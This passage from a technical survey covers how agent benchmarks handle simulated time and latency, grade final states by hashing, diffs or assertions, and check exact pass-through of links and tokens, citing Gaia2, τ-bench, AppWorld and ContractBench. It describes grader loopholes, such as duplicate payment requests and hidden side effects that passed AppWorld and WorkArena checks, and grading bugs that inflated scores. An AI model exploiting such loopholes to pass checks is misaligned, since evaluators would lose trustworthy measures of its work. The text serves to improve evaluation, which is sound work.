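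The larger sacrifice is concurrency. Barres and colleagues acknowledge that their clock cannot represent a process that runs alongside the agent, such as a live meeting or a conversation between coworkers that doesn't include the agent. Mail can arrive during each 30-second turn, but the agent never sees a coworker's change half finished, as it could in real office software.

### Generation time charged to the world

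*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) has 1,120 scenarios on a simulated smartphone with 12 apps, built on the *ARE* platform. The simulated clock advances by the time each model actually takes to generate its next action, and messages can arrive or orders can change during that time. The clock stops only after the agent has reported to the user and is waiting for another instruction.

One group of scenarios specifically tests timing. In one, the agent must ask several colleagues who is supposed to order a cab, and order one itself if nobody answers within three minutes. The grader accepts timed actions up to 5 seconds early or 25 seconds late. Each scenario in the group fits within five minutes, so a model that reasons for a minute before each action has time for only a few actions.

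As GPT-5's reasoning effort increased, it got better at ordinary multi-step tasks, which the benchmark calls Execution, but worse at timed ones. The figures are pass rates in percent.

| GPT-5 reasoning effort | Execution scenarios | Time scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 31.9 | 5.2 |
| Low | 52.7 | 2.3 |
| High | 69.2 | 0.0 |

Froger and colleagues reran the Time scenarios with generation taking no simulated time, to separate slow generation from other causes of failure. GPT-5 at high effort rose from 0.0% to 34.4% and Claude 4 Sonnet from 8.1% to 26.7%, which reversed the order of the two models. Slowness was only part of the problem, since GPT-5 still failed about two-thirds of the time without it. Both models date from 2025, so the size of the effect is now more interesting than the individual scores.

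The harness can also add delay, so the researchers tested one that let a model make several calls at once. On the Time scenarios, GPT-5 at low effort finished 207 seconds sooner on average. Its pass rate fell from 2.3% to 1.0%, but that difference means little with rates so close to zero. Claude 4 Sonnet's pass rate rose slightly, from 8.1% to 9.5%, still far below its score when generation time wasn't counted.

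Under this clock, a fast model passes the $40 task and a slow model fails it, although both face the same locked ticket, follow the same sensible plan and make equally good decisions. The fast model posts the link at 12:00:08, and the service writes the note at 12:00:13, before the colleague locks the ticket. The slow model posts the link at 12:00:40, when the ticket is already locked, and finds at 12:01:20 that the note is missing. Its next turn ends at 12:02:00, 20 seconds after the link has expired. The slow model would also pass if the provider moved it to servers five times as fast.

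Generation time includes delays unrelated to the model, such as outages and rate limits. Froger and colleagues handle these by pausing the simulated world while they wait for a response, then moving the clock forward by a matching amount of simulated generation time. Barres and colleagues object that *Gaia2* still measures this time from the client's side, so the score depends on how a provider serves the model. They also point out that the benchmark's real-time runs against rate-limited APIs had to be left out because nobody could reproduce them.

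### Real time for work, jumps for waiting

A clock that follows real time is impractical for long tests, since a task that covers a month would take a month. Jung and colleagues combine real time with the event queue. Their scheduler repeatedly checks whether the agent, one of its tools or a background job is busy. If so, the simulated clock advances in real time, and events occur as they fall due. Otherwise, the clock jumps to the next event. *Gaia2* can also skip ahead, but only when the agent calls one of the wait tools.

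In one trace of a *Gaia2* scenario, the agent invites four people to a film night. Their replies are due 107, 159, 189 and 200 seconds after the agent tells the user which day it chose. When the agent has nothing left to do, the clock jumps 102 seconds to the first reply. It then runs in real time while the agent books a cab for that guest, and jumps twice more, by 15 and 18 seconds, to other replies. The agent creates the calendar event 12.9 seconds after the last reply, soon enough to pass the scenario. The run covers 334 simulated seconds in 201 real seconds.

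Simulated clocks save far more time in longer tests. MetaClaw's 30 working days span 40 calendar days, and Jung and colleagues ran them 100 times with various models and memory systems. The median run took 5.9 real hours, which is 162 times faster than real time. All the runs combined were 142 times faster. In one run that they traced in detail, the clock jumped 70 times and skipped 39.5 simulated days in 22 real seconds. The agent's work took up nearly all of that run's 11 hours. The short scenarios in *Gaia2* contain much less idle time. The clock jumped in about half of the timed runs, and the largest speedup was a factor of 4.3.

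To test whether skipping time changes the results, Jung and colleagues ran the same agent on 50 *Gaia2* scenarios, using the original software and their own, with and without jumps. They repeated each scenario seven times on each version. They first changed the original software's rule for ending a run, which could stop the agent at its first progress message. Every scheduled event arrived in the right order and within two seconds of its due time. Pass rates overlapped, and outcomes differed between versions about as often as between repeated runs on the same version. This is good evidence that the jumps did not change the results in these scenarios, though it comes from a single agent with a small model, Haiku 4.5.

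The hybrid's advantage is that ordinary software works without changes. A test suite takes its usual time, and a program with a 30-second timeout gets its 30 seconds. If the clock jumped while such a program was running, it could trigger the timeout early, so the scheduler has to track every job in progress. If a background process were not registered as busy, the clock could jump past the moment when it should have finished.

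The hybrid can also deliver notifications while the agent is working. In *Gaia2* runs with Claude Code, 36% of notifications arrived in the middle of a series of tool calls. In one case, three waited about seven seconds for a tool to finish, and the agent then handled them together. A slightly faster tool could have returned before some of them arrived. The step at which an agent learns something therefore depends on real execution speed, so two runs with identical decisions can give the agent different information at the same step.

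Real latency also affects the scores. Jung and colleagues say their *Gaia2* results partly reflect the speed of each harness and server. Claude Sonnet 5 passed 29.4% of the timed scenarios with the Hermes harness and 13.8% with Codex, even though it did slightly better with Codex on ordinary multi-step tasks (78.1% against 73.8%). Slower responses may explain that gap, but the scores alone cannot separate the effect of speed from that of other differences between the harnesses.

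### Whether latency should count

The argument for counting latency is that real deadlines apply whatever the cause of the delay. The receipt link expires after 100 seconds whether the model spent them reasoning or waiting for a server. Froger and colleagues consider the poor scores of slow reasoners a useful finding because they show that agents need to judge when a quick answer is good enough and save longer reasoning for harder steps. A clock that advances by a fixed amount each turn gives an agent no reason to learn this, and it would hide that the most capable version of GPT-5 was too slow to be useful for five-minute errands at the speed its users got.

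However, a score that includes latency depends on the harness, the provider and the week of the test as well as the model. Other researchers can't reproduce it later because the servers will have changed. In *LongBusBench*, the median delay was at least four times the server's median response time, so counting the full delay would have penalized models largely for time spent in the researchers' queue. For this reason, Barres and colleagues leave latency out when they compare models, although they offer it as an optional setting.

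Their case seems stronger for published comparisons, where the aim is to learn something about the model that will still hold after the provider buys new hardware. But a company choosing an agent for its own support desk will use one provider and one harness, so it should measure latency on that setup, including when the service is slow.

Barres and colleagues also include a middle option, which advances the clock according to the number of tokens (the short pieces of text that a model produces). At a set rate of 50 tokens per simulated second, a 400-token reply would take 8 simulated seconds and a 2,000-token reply would take 40, on any server. This penalizes long reasoning without penalizing delays caused by a busy data center. But it ignores the real difference in speed between large and small models, and a token doesn't represent the same amount of text in every model.

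Froger and colleagues report two scores, which takes more work than reporting one but is more informative. GPT-5 could do about a third of the timed tasks when given unlimited thinking time, and none of them at the speed at which OpenAI served it. Readers need both figures to decide whether to wait for a better model or a faster server.

The choice of clock matters more when fewer turns fit inside the deadline. If the receipt link lasted a day, any clock that advanced by seconds or minutes per turn would give almost the same result, but when the link lasts 100 seconds, the choice can decide the outcome. A tester who is unsure can lengthen the delays and check whether the results change. *LongBusBench* doubled every delay and added a minute, and waiting times under its best controller were only 3.1% longer than with the clock paused.

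## Comparing the final state with the required state

When simulated services reset exactly and share one clock, every run ends in a definite final state. A program can grade the run by comparing that state with the one the task requires, but it needs a rule for what counts as a match. The program will reject correct work if the rule is too strict and accept damage if it is too loose. Benchmarks generally hash the two states and test for equality, compare lists of changes, or run a set of checks written for the task.

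The $40 task is small enough to write out in full. Suppose the customer is C7 and the ticket is T3.

| Record | Before the run | After a correct run |
|---|---|---|
| Charges | None | Charge 1: $40, customer C7 |
| Note on ticket T3 | Empty | The receipt link for charge 1 |
| Address of customer C7 | 12 Elm Street | 12 Elm Street |

### Hash equality

The strictest rule accepts only the final state that the reference solution, a known correct sequence of calls, would have produced.

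1. Save the agent's final state.
2. Load a fresh copy of the starting state.
3. Replay the reference solution on that copy.
4. Write both final states in the same canonical form and compute a hash of each.
5. Pass the run if the hashes are equal.

Replaying the solution, rather than storing a finished answer, updates the required state when someone corrects a price in the starting data. But a bug in a tool affects the final and required states equally, so the hashes still match if the charging tool records $4 for every $40 request.

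The canonical form is needed because a hash function works on bytes, and programs can write the same record as bytes in several ways. Suppose the replay produces this charge:

`{"amount": 40, "created": "12:00:03", "customer": "C7"}`

Each of the records below describes the same charge, but each has a different hash.

| Agent's record | What differs | Rule that removes the difference |
|---|---|---|
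| `{"customer": "C7", "amount": 40, "created": "12:00:03"}` | Order of the keys | Sort the keys |
| `{"amount": 40.0, "created": "12:00:03", "customer": "C7"}` | Number format | Store money as whole cents |
| `{"amount": 40, "created": "12:00:33", "customer": "C7"}` | The agent took one more turn before charging | Leave out creation times |

A canonical form is a set of such rules, chosen so that equivalent states always produce the same bytes. *CFAgentBench* (Srivastava, 2026), a benchmark of construction-finance work, requires every simulated application to save its state in a fixed order. An automatic test rebuilds each starting state from the same inputs and checks that the saved copies are identical byte for byte.

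The rules can also remove too much. Sorting is right for a list of charges but wrong for a music queue, where the order matters. Creation times are usually irrelevant, but the expiry time of a receipt link is not. Generated identifiers are harder to handle because other records refer to them. If the canonical form deleted charge numbers, a ticket with the receipt for an old charge would look the same as one with the right receipt. It is safer to match each generated record with its counterpart in the required state before comparing their contents. *StateForge* (2026), a method for producing agents' training data, does this.

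The receipt link's text depends on when the service issued it. In the comparisons below, we assume that the canonical form replaces a valid link with its charge number. Checking that the agent copied the link exactly is a separate task.

### How τ-bench grades a run

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, applied this approach to 115 retail and 50 airline tasks, in which the agent talks to a simulated customer and changes a database. The score is a product of two parts, each either 0 or 1:

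*r* = *r_action* × *r_output*

The first part is 1 if the final database is identical to the required one. The second is 1 if the agent's messages contain every required piece of text. In one retail task, the customer returns a water bottle and asks how much money each of two options would save. The return must be the only change to the database, and the agent's messages must include "54.04" and "41.64". The agent can look up any information, in any order.

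The text check is looser than the database check. Chen (2026) found in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* that a required number also counts when it appears inside a longer one, so "154.04" would satisfy a check for "54.04".

Chen also traced the order of operations in the benchmark's code. The grader hashes the agent's database, resets that same database, replays the reference solution in it, hashes the result and compares the two hashes. It never restores the agent's data. This doesn't affect the first verdict, because the grader has already saved the agent's hash. But Chen's harness graded each run again after the session ended. By then the database held the reference solution's result, so the grader was comparing that result with itself.

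Of Chen's 4,320 runs, 4,194 passed the database check. When Chen replayed the agents' recorded calls on a clean database, only 2,883 passed. The overall success rate fell from 94.3% to 65.5%, and the agent that had scored highest dropped to third of four.

The replay can also contaminate the logs. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) examined 2,334 airline runs published by the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) and found that in 68% of them, the grader's calls were recorded as the agent's. In 58 runs, the agent had made no tool calls, yet the log showed the complete correct sequence. Replaying the solution on a separate copy, as in step 2 above, would have prevented both errors.

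Hash equality catches every collateral change (one the task did not ask for), as long as the canonical form keeps the affected field, so the task author doesn't have to predict what an agent might damage. But unequal hashes don't show what went wrong. An agent that failed to charge the customer gets the same result as one that misspelled a note.

### Measuring the difference

A state diff lists the differences between two states, so it can show where a run went wrong. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) use one in *ComplexMCP* to grade 47 tasks across seven simulated applications. They store the state as a nested dictionary, in which every value has a path, such as customers → C7 → address. At each path *p*, the grader compares the starting value *S₀*(*p*), the required value *G*(*p*) and the final value *S₁*(*p*). It skips timestamps and random identifiers.

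The grader then computes three counts. The expression **1**[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, and Σ sums the results over all compared paths.

*T* = Σ **1**[*G*(*p*) ≠ *S₀*(*p*)]

*M* = Σ **1**[*G*(*p*) ≠ *S₀*(*p*) and *S₁*(*p*) = *G*(*p*)]

*M_b* = Σ **1**[*G*(*p*) = *S₀*(*p*) and *S₁*(*p*) ≠ *G*(*p*)]

*T* is the number of required changes, *M* is the number the agent got right, and *M_b* is the number of values that should have stayed the same but didn't. The completion rate is *R_c* = *M*/*T*, and the "misbehaving rate" is *R_b* = *M_b*/*T*. A run passes only if *R_c* = 1 and *R_b* = 0.

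The $40 task requires three changes: the charge's amount, its customer and the note on the ticket. If the agent makes all three but also alters the customer's address, *M* = 3 and *M_b* = 1, so *R_c* = 1 and *R_b* = 1/3. If it instead charges the customer twice, the second charge adds two unwanted values and *R_b* = 2/3, provided the grader also compares paths that exist only in the final state. A single charge of $45 lowers *M* to 2 but leaves *M_b* at 0, because the amount was supposed to change.

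This pass rule gives the same verdict as hash equality, but the diff also describes any failures. *R_c* = 1 means that every value that should have changed is now correct, and *R_b* = 0 means that every other value is unchanged. When both hold, the final state equals the required state at every compared path, so hashes of those paths would also be equal.

Gemini 3 Flash, the best model that Li and colleagues tested, made 85.8% of the required changes on average but passed only 55.3% of the tasks. The most widespread failure was to assume that nothing was left over from before the task. In one example, the agent added items to a shopping cart that already held a banana, then checked out without looking at the cart's contents.

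An agent can have a low rate of unwanted changes because it does little, rather than because it is careful. GPT-5.1 had the lowest rate of any model, 1.4%, but it passed only 19.1% of the tasks and averaged 2.6 valid tool calls per task, compared with 10.2 for Gemini 3 Flash.

The counts also don't measure harm. In the $40 example, a second charge counts as two unwanted changes only because the charge record has two fields. *StateForge* counts an unexpected dictionary by the number of values inside it, but counts a list of any length as one unit. The size of the penalty therefore depends partly on how the records are laid out.

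### Expected and forbidden changes

A grader can also work from the changes alone, without a complete required state. Each task in *CFAgentBench* lists changes that must appear in the diff and changes that must not. Srivastava took the idea from AppWorld. If a grader checks only the required changes, a weak agent can pass even if it also makes many wrong ones, such as posting an accounting entry that nobody requested.

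In one task, the agent must handle a $101,700 change to the work on a construction job. It must decide whether the change increases the value of the customer's contract or only moves money within the company's budget, then record the change and leave it for a manager to approve.

| Part of the grader | Content |
|---|---|
| Expected change | A new change order for job 3100, for $101,700, that leaves the contract value alone and has the status "pending" |
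| Forbidden changes | Approving the change order; raising the contract value when the change is internal |
| Required reply | The agent's classification of the change |

Writing the forbidden list makes the author think about the most damaging mistakes, and lets the grader name each one that occurs. But the list covers only the mistakes its author thought of. If a grader checked only the lists of expected and forbidden changes, an agent could alter a supplier's bank details without failing if neither list included that change. Checking that everything outside the expected changes stayed the same would close this gap.

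*CFAgentBench* also forbids some changes that other benchmarks would require. In 26 of its 40 executable tasks, the agent must prepare a step such as a payment or an electronic signature and leave it for a person to approve. An agent that carries out the payment fails, even if the amount and recipient are correct. Under that policy, the $40 task would correctly end with a charge awaiting approval, and our reference solution would fail. The required state depends on what the user asked for and what the agent has permission to do.

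### Assertion programs

An assertion is a statement about the records that must be true for the run to pass, such as "there is exactly one new charge". A grader made of assertions doesn't need to store a complete answer. *Thinkingbox*, a benchmark of 507 business tasks, states the rule as a product of *m* checks, each worth 0 or 1:

*V* = *c₁* × *c₂* × … × *c_m*

A run fails if any check fails. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), who introduced Thinkingbox in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, credit AppWorld's tests with accepting alternative solutions while detecting collateral changes. Any series of calls can pass if the resulting records satisfy the tests.

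*Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (Abrich, 2026) shows how this works in a task about a work dinner. The agent must send a payment request to each coworker who hasn't paid their share. In the version Abrich describes, three still owe. The tests check the following:

- The agent gave the expected answer.
- Only the expected database tables changed.
- No existing payment request was edited or deleted.
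- Each new request matches the share that its recipient owes.

Checking which tables changed is a simple way to catch collateral changes. If the agent edited a contact while sending the requests, an unexpected table would change and the run would fail. But the check can't catch an extra change inside a table that was supposed to change. Abrich sent one of the three payment requests twice, and the run still passed. The tests matched requests to coworkers by recipient, so the duplicate merged with the original, and no test counted the requests.

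Abrich repeated the last change in 16 types of AppWorld task. The repeat altered the data in five of those types, and the tests caught it in three and missed it in two. Abrich wrote these faulty runs after reading the tests, so the results don't show how often agents exploit such gaps. But agents do make this mistake. In AppWorld's own baseline results, they made the same payment-request call twice in 29 failed runs.

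The repair added one assertion for each of the two task types. For the dinner task, the new assertion required exactly one new request per coworker who still owed money. The repaired tests rejected all six duplicate runs and accepted all six correct ones. They also accepted 13 earlier agent runs that the original tests had passed. In one of those 13, the agent had started playing music when the task was only to add songs to a queue, so the repaired tests still missed a collateral change.

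Where the grader looks for collateral changes also matters. WorkArena, a set of browser tasks on the business platform ServiceNow, uses a script in the web page to detect when an agent fills in a field outside the task. The script stores its warning in the page, so the warning is lost when submitting the form loads a new page. When Abrich ran the grader only once, after submission, it passed all 36 valid runs with an unrequested field. The saved records contained the extra values, so a state diff would have found them.

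For the $40 task, the following assertions are enough.

1. There is exactly one new charge, for $40, to customer C7.
2. The note on ticket T3 contains a valid receipt link for that charge.
3. No other record has changed.

The word "exactly" makes the check fail on a double charge, and the last assertion makes it fail on the altered address. *Agent-Diff* (Pysklo et al.) uses the same combination and specifies how many times each required change should occur.

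### The same runs under each method

In the last run in this table, the agent did the task correctly but wrote "Receipt:" in front of the link. The reference solution saved only the link, and the task didn't specify the wording.

| Run | Hash equality | State diff | Assertions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct charge and link | Pass | Pass (*R_c* = 1, *R_b* = 0) | Pass |
| No charge, so no link | Fail | Fail (*R_c* = 0, *R_b* = 0) | Fail, no new charge |
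| Correct, but the address changed | Fail | Fail (*R_c* = 1, *R_b* = 1/3) | Fail, another record changed |
| Customer charged twice | Fail | Fail (*R_c* = 1, *R_b* = 2/3) | Fail, two new charges |
| Correct, with "Receipt:" before the link | Fail | Fail (*R_c* = 2/3, *R_b* = 0) | Pass |

The methods give different results only for the last run. Hash equality and the diff both reject it even though the agent completed the task, which is a false fail. The assertions accept it because they check that the note contains the link, not that the note is identical to the author's.

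That makes assertions the best choice for this task, but they are also the easiest to get wrong. Without "exactly" and the last assertion, the program would pass the double charge and the altered address. Assertions also take more work, since someone has to write them for every task, while a hash grader needs only a reference solution. For a large set of narrowly defined tasks, hashing may be the safer option.

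### More than one right answer

A benchmark that stores one answer per task can avoid failing correct runs by ensuring that each task has only one correct answer. Yao and colleagues wrote each customer's instructions so that the company's policy and the customer's preferences allowed a single outcome. If the instructions didn't specify a payment method, for example, the simulated customer might choose a different card in each run, which would change the final database. To find such ambiguities, they ran every retail task more than 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo and inspected the tasks with few or no passes. *ComplexMCP* also limits each task to one outcome.

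This makes grading simple, but it excludes many ordinary tasks where the user doesn't care about some details. Storing several accepted states helps only when there are few of them. If the $40 task allowed either of two cards and any of three places on the ticket, it would already have six accepted states.

Assertions can cover all six at once, but they also depend on what their author foresaw. If the agent attached the receipt link to the ticket instead of writing it in the note, our second assertion would fail a run that many users would accept.

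*Anchor* (Rana and Ivanov, 2026) offers a more general solution for tasks with explicit rules and a measurable goal. It expresses each business problem as constraints and a quantity to optimize, such as total spending. A solver finds the best possible value, and the grader accepts any final state that satisfies the constraints and achieves that value.

In one of their examples, two customers each order ten units of a product. The warehouse has five, and two suppliers offer the rest at the same price and delivery time. The agent can give the stock to either customer and buy from either supplier. That allows four correct outcomes, before counting different order times, and a stored answer would match at most one of them.

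The method produced 300 tasks in a real business system, Odoo. The graders averaged 56 checks for easy tasks and 123 for hard ones. Ten practitioners spent about 40 hours in total describing the work and reviewing early tasks, and the researchers turned their input into 29 reusable patterns. Because the instructions and the grader come from the same specification, they are less likely to conflict, but a wrong business rule in the specification can end up in both. The method also needs a goal that a solver can optimize, so it would suit purchasing better than resolving a complaint politely.

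### When nothing should change

Sometimes the agent should leave the records unchanged, such as when a customer asks a question or requests a refund that the company's policy forbids. An agent that checks the policy and refuses leaves the same database as one that crashes before its first call, so comparing states can't distinguish them. The formulas in *ComplexMCP* don't cover this case, because *T* = 0 and both rates would require division by zero.

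This affected one set of published results. HAL's general-purpose agent often ended its conversations in a way that did not trigger τ-bench's grader, and HAL recorded those runs as failures. When Liu graded them later, the agent's pass rate rose from 30% to 43% on the 41 airline tasks whose reference solutions read or change the database. Most of the increase came from tasks that only require reading, which pass the database check whenever the agent leaves the data unchanged. On tasks that require a change, it rose only from 28% to 33%.

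Checking the reply for required text helps when the user has asked a question, because the agent must find the answer. For refusals, a tester can pair each task with a nearly identical one in which the policy allows the request. An agent that never acts will pass the refusal task but fail the allowed one. Running a do-nothing agent on the whole benchmark shows how many tasks an agent can pass without acting.

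### Damage undone before the end

The final state doesn't show how the agent reached it. If the agent changes a customer's address by mistake, notices and changes it back, all three methods pass the run because the final address is correct. In a real company, a parcel might have gone to the wrong house in the meantime. The order of events can matter even when nothing needs undoing. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that their grader will pass an agent that returns an item without first getting the customer's confirmation, although the policy requires it.

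An environment can keep mistakes visible in the final state by preventing agents from undoing their changes. The environment in *Where Knowledge and Authority Sit Changes What an Agent Benchmark Can Resolve* (2026) has no operation that restores an earlier state, so a mistaken change is still there when the grader compares the databases. However, this design rules out testing whether an agent can repair its mistakes, which is a useful skill.

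It is usually better to let the agent make repairs and to keep a record it can't alter. AppWorld counts every row that a call adds, updates or removes, and Abrich used these counters to check whether repeated calls had changed anything. Changing an address and then restoring it would add two to the count, but the counter alone would not show what the agent had changed. A fuller solution is an effect ledger, a hidden list of every action that took effect, including those the agent later undid.

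## Hash checks on links, tokens and other values the agent must pass on

The comparisons of final state relied on the grader being able to recognize a valid receipt link and replace it with its charge number. Recognizing a valid link takes care because a link can stop working if one character changes between the payment service and the ticket. An agent can reword most of what it reads from a tool, but it must pass on a few values unchanged and before a deadline.

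Signed download links are a common example. AWS's *Authenticating Requests*, a guide to S3 file storage, describes a link that contains its time of issue, a lifetime of one second to seven days, and a signature. When someone opens the link, S3 recalculates the signature from the request and denies access if the two signatures don't match.

OAuth, the protocol behind many "sign in with" buttons, uses a random "state" value. An application includes the value when it sends a user to another service to sign in, and the service must return it unchanged. If the returned value is different, the application stops the sign-in, because an attacker may have started it.

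Signed webhooks are even stricter. A webhook is a request that a service sends to another program when something happens, such as a payment. The sender attaches a code computed from the message body and a secret that both sides hold. If the receiver reformats the body before checking the code, it will reject a genuine message. Many senders also sign a timestamp so the receiver can refuse old messages.

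Wang and colleagues built *ContractBench* around values like these. They point out that earlier benchmarks didn't penalize an agent for paraphrasing or even losing a tool's output, as long as it reached the right final state.

### One changed character

*ContractBench* uses SHA-256, a hash function that turns any data into 256 bits, usually written as 64 hexadecimal digits. The hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3, although the two inputs differ by only one bit. Nobody has published two different inputs with the same SHA-256 hash, so a grader can treat data with equal hashes as identical.

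Suppose the receipt link for the $40 charge ends like this, after the payment service's address:

`/receipt?file=C7%2F1.pdf&expires=120140&sig=7d3e9a`

The characters `%2F` are an escaped slash, and a real signature would be much longer. Software along the way could easily produce either altered version below.

| Version | Text | Length | SHA-256 hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| As issued | `/receipt?file=C7%2F1.pdf&expires=120140&sig=7d3e9a` | 50 bytes | The expected one |
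| Slash decoded | `/receipt?file=C7/1.pdf&expires=120140&sig=7d3e9a` | 48 bytes | Different |
| Parameters reordered | `/receipt?expires=120140&file=C7%2F1.pdf&sig=7d3e9a` | 50 bytes | Different |

The hash check accepts only the first link, even though all three contain the same file name, expiry time and signature, and a person glancing at the ticket would probably call them the same link.

Whether the real service would reject the other two depends on how it signs. AWS describes the following steps for its own requests.

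1. Write the request in a fixed format, with each parameter escaped and the parameters sorted by name.
2. Hash that text.
3. Combine the hash with the date, the region and the name of the service.
4. Derive a signing key from the customer's secret key, the date, the region and the service.
5. Use the signing key to compute a code for the combined text, and add the code to the request.

The service then repeats the process to verify the result. Because both sides sort the parameters first, reordering alone should not break an S3 link. Wang and colleagues nevertheless cite Amazon's scheme as one that depends on the exact order. A service that signed the raw text would reject a reordered link.

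A byte-for-byte check can be stricter than the service it imitates, in which case it fails values the service would accept. The agent should still copy values exactly, because it usually can't know how the service checks its links. The grader would match the service more closely if it ran the service's own verification wherever the tester can reproduce it.

The grader also has to find the link in the agent's note before hashing it. If the agent writes "Receipt:" in front of the link and a full stop after it, a badly written extraction rule will include the full stop, and the check will fail even though the agent copied the link correctly. When the grader has the original link, it can search the note for that text instead. Hashing gives the same result and is mainly useful when the value is very long or when the log shouldn't contain a working link or password.

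### The contract and its two conditions

Wang and colleagues call a value with these restrictions an *observation contract*, and define it as four things:

*C* = (*o*, *t_issue*, *τ*, *π*)

- *o* is the artifact, meaning the value that the tool returned.
- *t_issue* is the time of issue on the simulated clock.
- *τ* is the lifetime, which must be greater than zero.
- *π* is the integrity predicate, a test that returns 1 for an acceptable value and 0 for any other.

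In *ContractBench* the predicate compares hashes, so *π*(*o′*) = 1 when SHA-256(*o′*) equals the stored hash of *o*. The definition allows any other deterministic test, including the service's own signature check. The issue time and the lifetime give the validity window:

*W*(*C*) = [*t_issue*, *t_issue* + *τ*)

If the agent submits the value *o′* at time *t′*, it satisfies the contract when both conditions hold:

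*Sat*(*C*, *o′*, *t′*) = 1 if and only if *t′* ∈ *W*(*C*) and *π*(*o′*) = 1

A run with *n* contracts is compliant if *Sat*₁ × *Sat*₂ × … × *Sat_n* = 1, so one bad submission fails the whole run. For the receipt link, *t_issue* is 12:00:00 and *τ* is 100 seconds.

The two conditions are logically independent, as the possible submissions of the receipt link show.

| Time of submission | Link unchanged | Slash decoded |
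|---|---|---|
| 12:01:30 | Satisfies the contract | Integrity failure |
| 12:02:00 | Validity failure | Both failures |

The general proof works the same way. It pairs a time inside the window and a time outside it with the original value and a value that the predicate rejects. The four combinations fill the four cells for any contract whose predicate rejects something. So requesting a fresh link fixes an expired one but doesn't stop the software from decoding the slash in the new copy. The proof doesn't show that agents' skill at using a value in time is unrelated to their skill at passing it on unchanged. Experiments would have to test that.

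The definition and the grading rule conflict at the moment of expiry. The round bracket at the end of *W*(*C*) excludes that moment, so a link submitted at exactly 12:01:40 is too late. But the same link is on time under the paper's criterion for a successful run, *t_fetch* ≤ *t_issue* + *τ*. Such a tie would almost never occur on a real clock, but on a simulated clock that advances 20 seconds per call, the fifth call after the link's issue arrives at exactly 12:01:40. Two laboratories could both follow the paper and reach opposite verdicts on that run, so a tester should choose one rule and include a test case at the moment of expiry.

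### Grading from the request log

Each *ContractBench* task consists of four files: the settings for difficulty and time limits, the agent's instructions, a small web server that imitates the API on a simulated clock, and the grading program. The agent sees only the instructions and the server's responses. A seed fixes the order of the resources, the contents of the tokens and small variations in timing.

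One example task gives the agent three download links that last 10, 30 and 60 seconds, and each download takes 8 seconds. If the agent works from the shortest-lived link to the longest-lived, the downloads begin at 0, 8 and 16 seconds and all three links are still valid. If it works in the opposite order, it reaches the 10-second link 6 seconds too late. The second run fails only because of the order, since each call is correct on its own.

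The server records every request in a chronological log, together with any rule that the request broke. In a sample record, an agent tried at 42.3 seconds to use a file link with a 15-second lifetime, and the server recorded that the link had expired 27.3 seconds earlier. After the run, the grading program reads the log and returns a verdict and a label for the most serious failure.

The grader never reads the agent's own account of what it did. An agent gets no credit for reporting "I downloaded all three files", since the log shows whether it sent the requests, when they arrived and what they contained. *ClawEnvKit* (Li, Li et al., 2026) also grades actions from a log kept by the server, so agents get no credit for actions they only described. It reads the agent's final text as well, because some of its tasks ask for a written answer, such as a summary, and the quality of that answer can't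 be judged from a request log.

### Changes in the tool path

A server log shows which bytes arrived, but not what altered them. A tool interface, an HTTP library and other software may sit between the model's output and the service, and each can change a value. *ContractBench* reproduces five such changes, which a tester can switch on or off.

| Change | Typical cause | What could happen to the receipt link |
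|---|---|---|
| Truncation | The tool limits the length of its input | The end of the signature is missing |
| Line wrapping | Software splits a long string across lines | A line break appears in the middle |
| Re-encoding | An HTTP library normalizes escaped characters | `%2F` becomes a plain slash |
| Reordering | Intermediate software sorts the parameters | `expires` comes before `file` |
| Misleading display | A page shows a label in place of the address | The agent saves the word "Download" |

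A careful agent can handle some of these problems, for example by removing a line break or looking up the address behind a label. But truncation, re-encoding and reordering can happen after the model has written its tool call, so a model that copied the link perfectly could still fail. The agent's transcript may not show the change.

A tester can use the switches to find the cause of a failure. If an agent passes with re-encoding off and fails with it on, the library's change caused the failure, although a better agent might have worked around it. Wang and colleagues do not publish scores with each change on and off, so readers can't tell from their results how many of the corrupted values came from models that copied badly and how many from the software around them.

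### How models scored

In a study published in May 2026, Wang and colleagues tested 38 model variants from 15 families on 33 tasks. Each model attempted every task three times at temperature 0, for 99 runs per model.

| Model | Runs passed, out of 99 | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77 | 77.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 74 | 74.7% |
| GPT-5 | 70 | 70.7% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 70 | 70.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69 | 69.7% |
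| GPT-5.1 | 48 | 48.5% |
| GPT-4o | 23 | 23.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7 | 7.1% |

Opus 4.6 had a pass rate of 77.8%. It passed 25 tasks in all three runs, failed seven in all three, and passed the remaining one twice. Most models were similarly consistent, and the outcome never varied in 86.6% of the 733 model-task pairs with repeated runs. The score therefore depends heavily on which tasks are in the set, and Opus 4.6's lead of three passed runs over GPT-5.2 is not good evidence that it is better.

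All 14 models in the detailed tables failed the same four tasks. In one, the agent has to preserve an 8,192-byte URL throughout a conversation. Wang and colleagues see this as a limit of the models' architecture, but the tasks themselves may be faulty. According to Terminal-Bench's *Harbor-Index*, a set of 82 tasks selected from 6,627 candidates, a task that no leading agent solves is often broken rather than hard, for instance because the instructions don't match the grader. All 33 tasks have a reference solution that passes, so none is impossible, but whoever wrote a reference solution may have known something that the instructions leave out. Without the four tasks, Opus 4.6 would have passed 77 of 87 runs, or 88.5%.

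Wang and colleagues say that models near the frontier on either timing or copying collapse on the other, which would suggest that the two are separate skills, but their figures for the leading commercial models mostly suggest the opposite. Opus 4.6 had the highest pass rate both on the four tasks that mainly test timing (75%) and on the five that mainly test copying (100%). GPT-5.1 was well below GPT-5 on both. The comparison is rough because each group has so few tasks.

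The figures are for models available in early 2026 and probably understate what current models can do. No scores for later models appear to be public.

### Explaining the differences between models

The paper draws causal conclusions from two patterns in the scores, and its experiments don't isolate the causes of either.

The first is a jump within the Qwen 3.5 family, where the model with 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) passed no runs and the 9-billion model passed 56.6%. Scores then rose slowly, to 64.6% at 27 billion and 70.7% for the largest model. Wang and colleagues conclude that "mid-trajectory restraint", rather than the ability to call tools, appears between the two smallest sizes.

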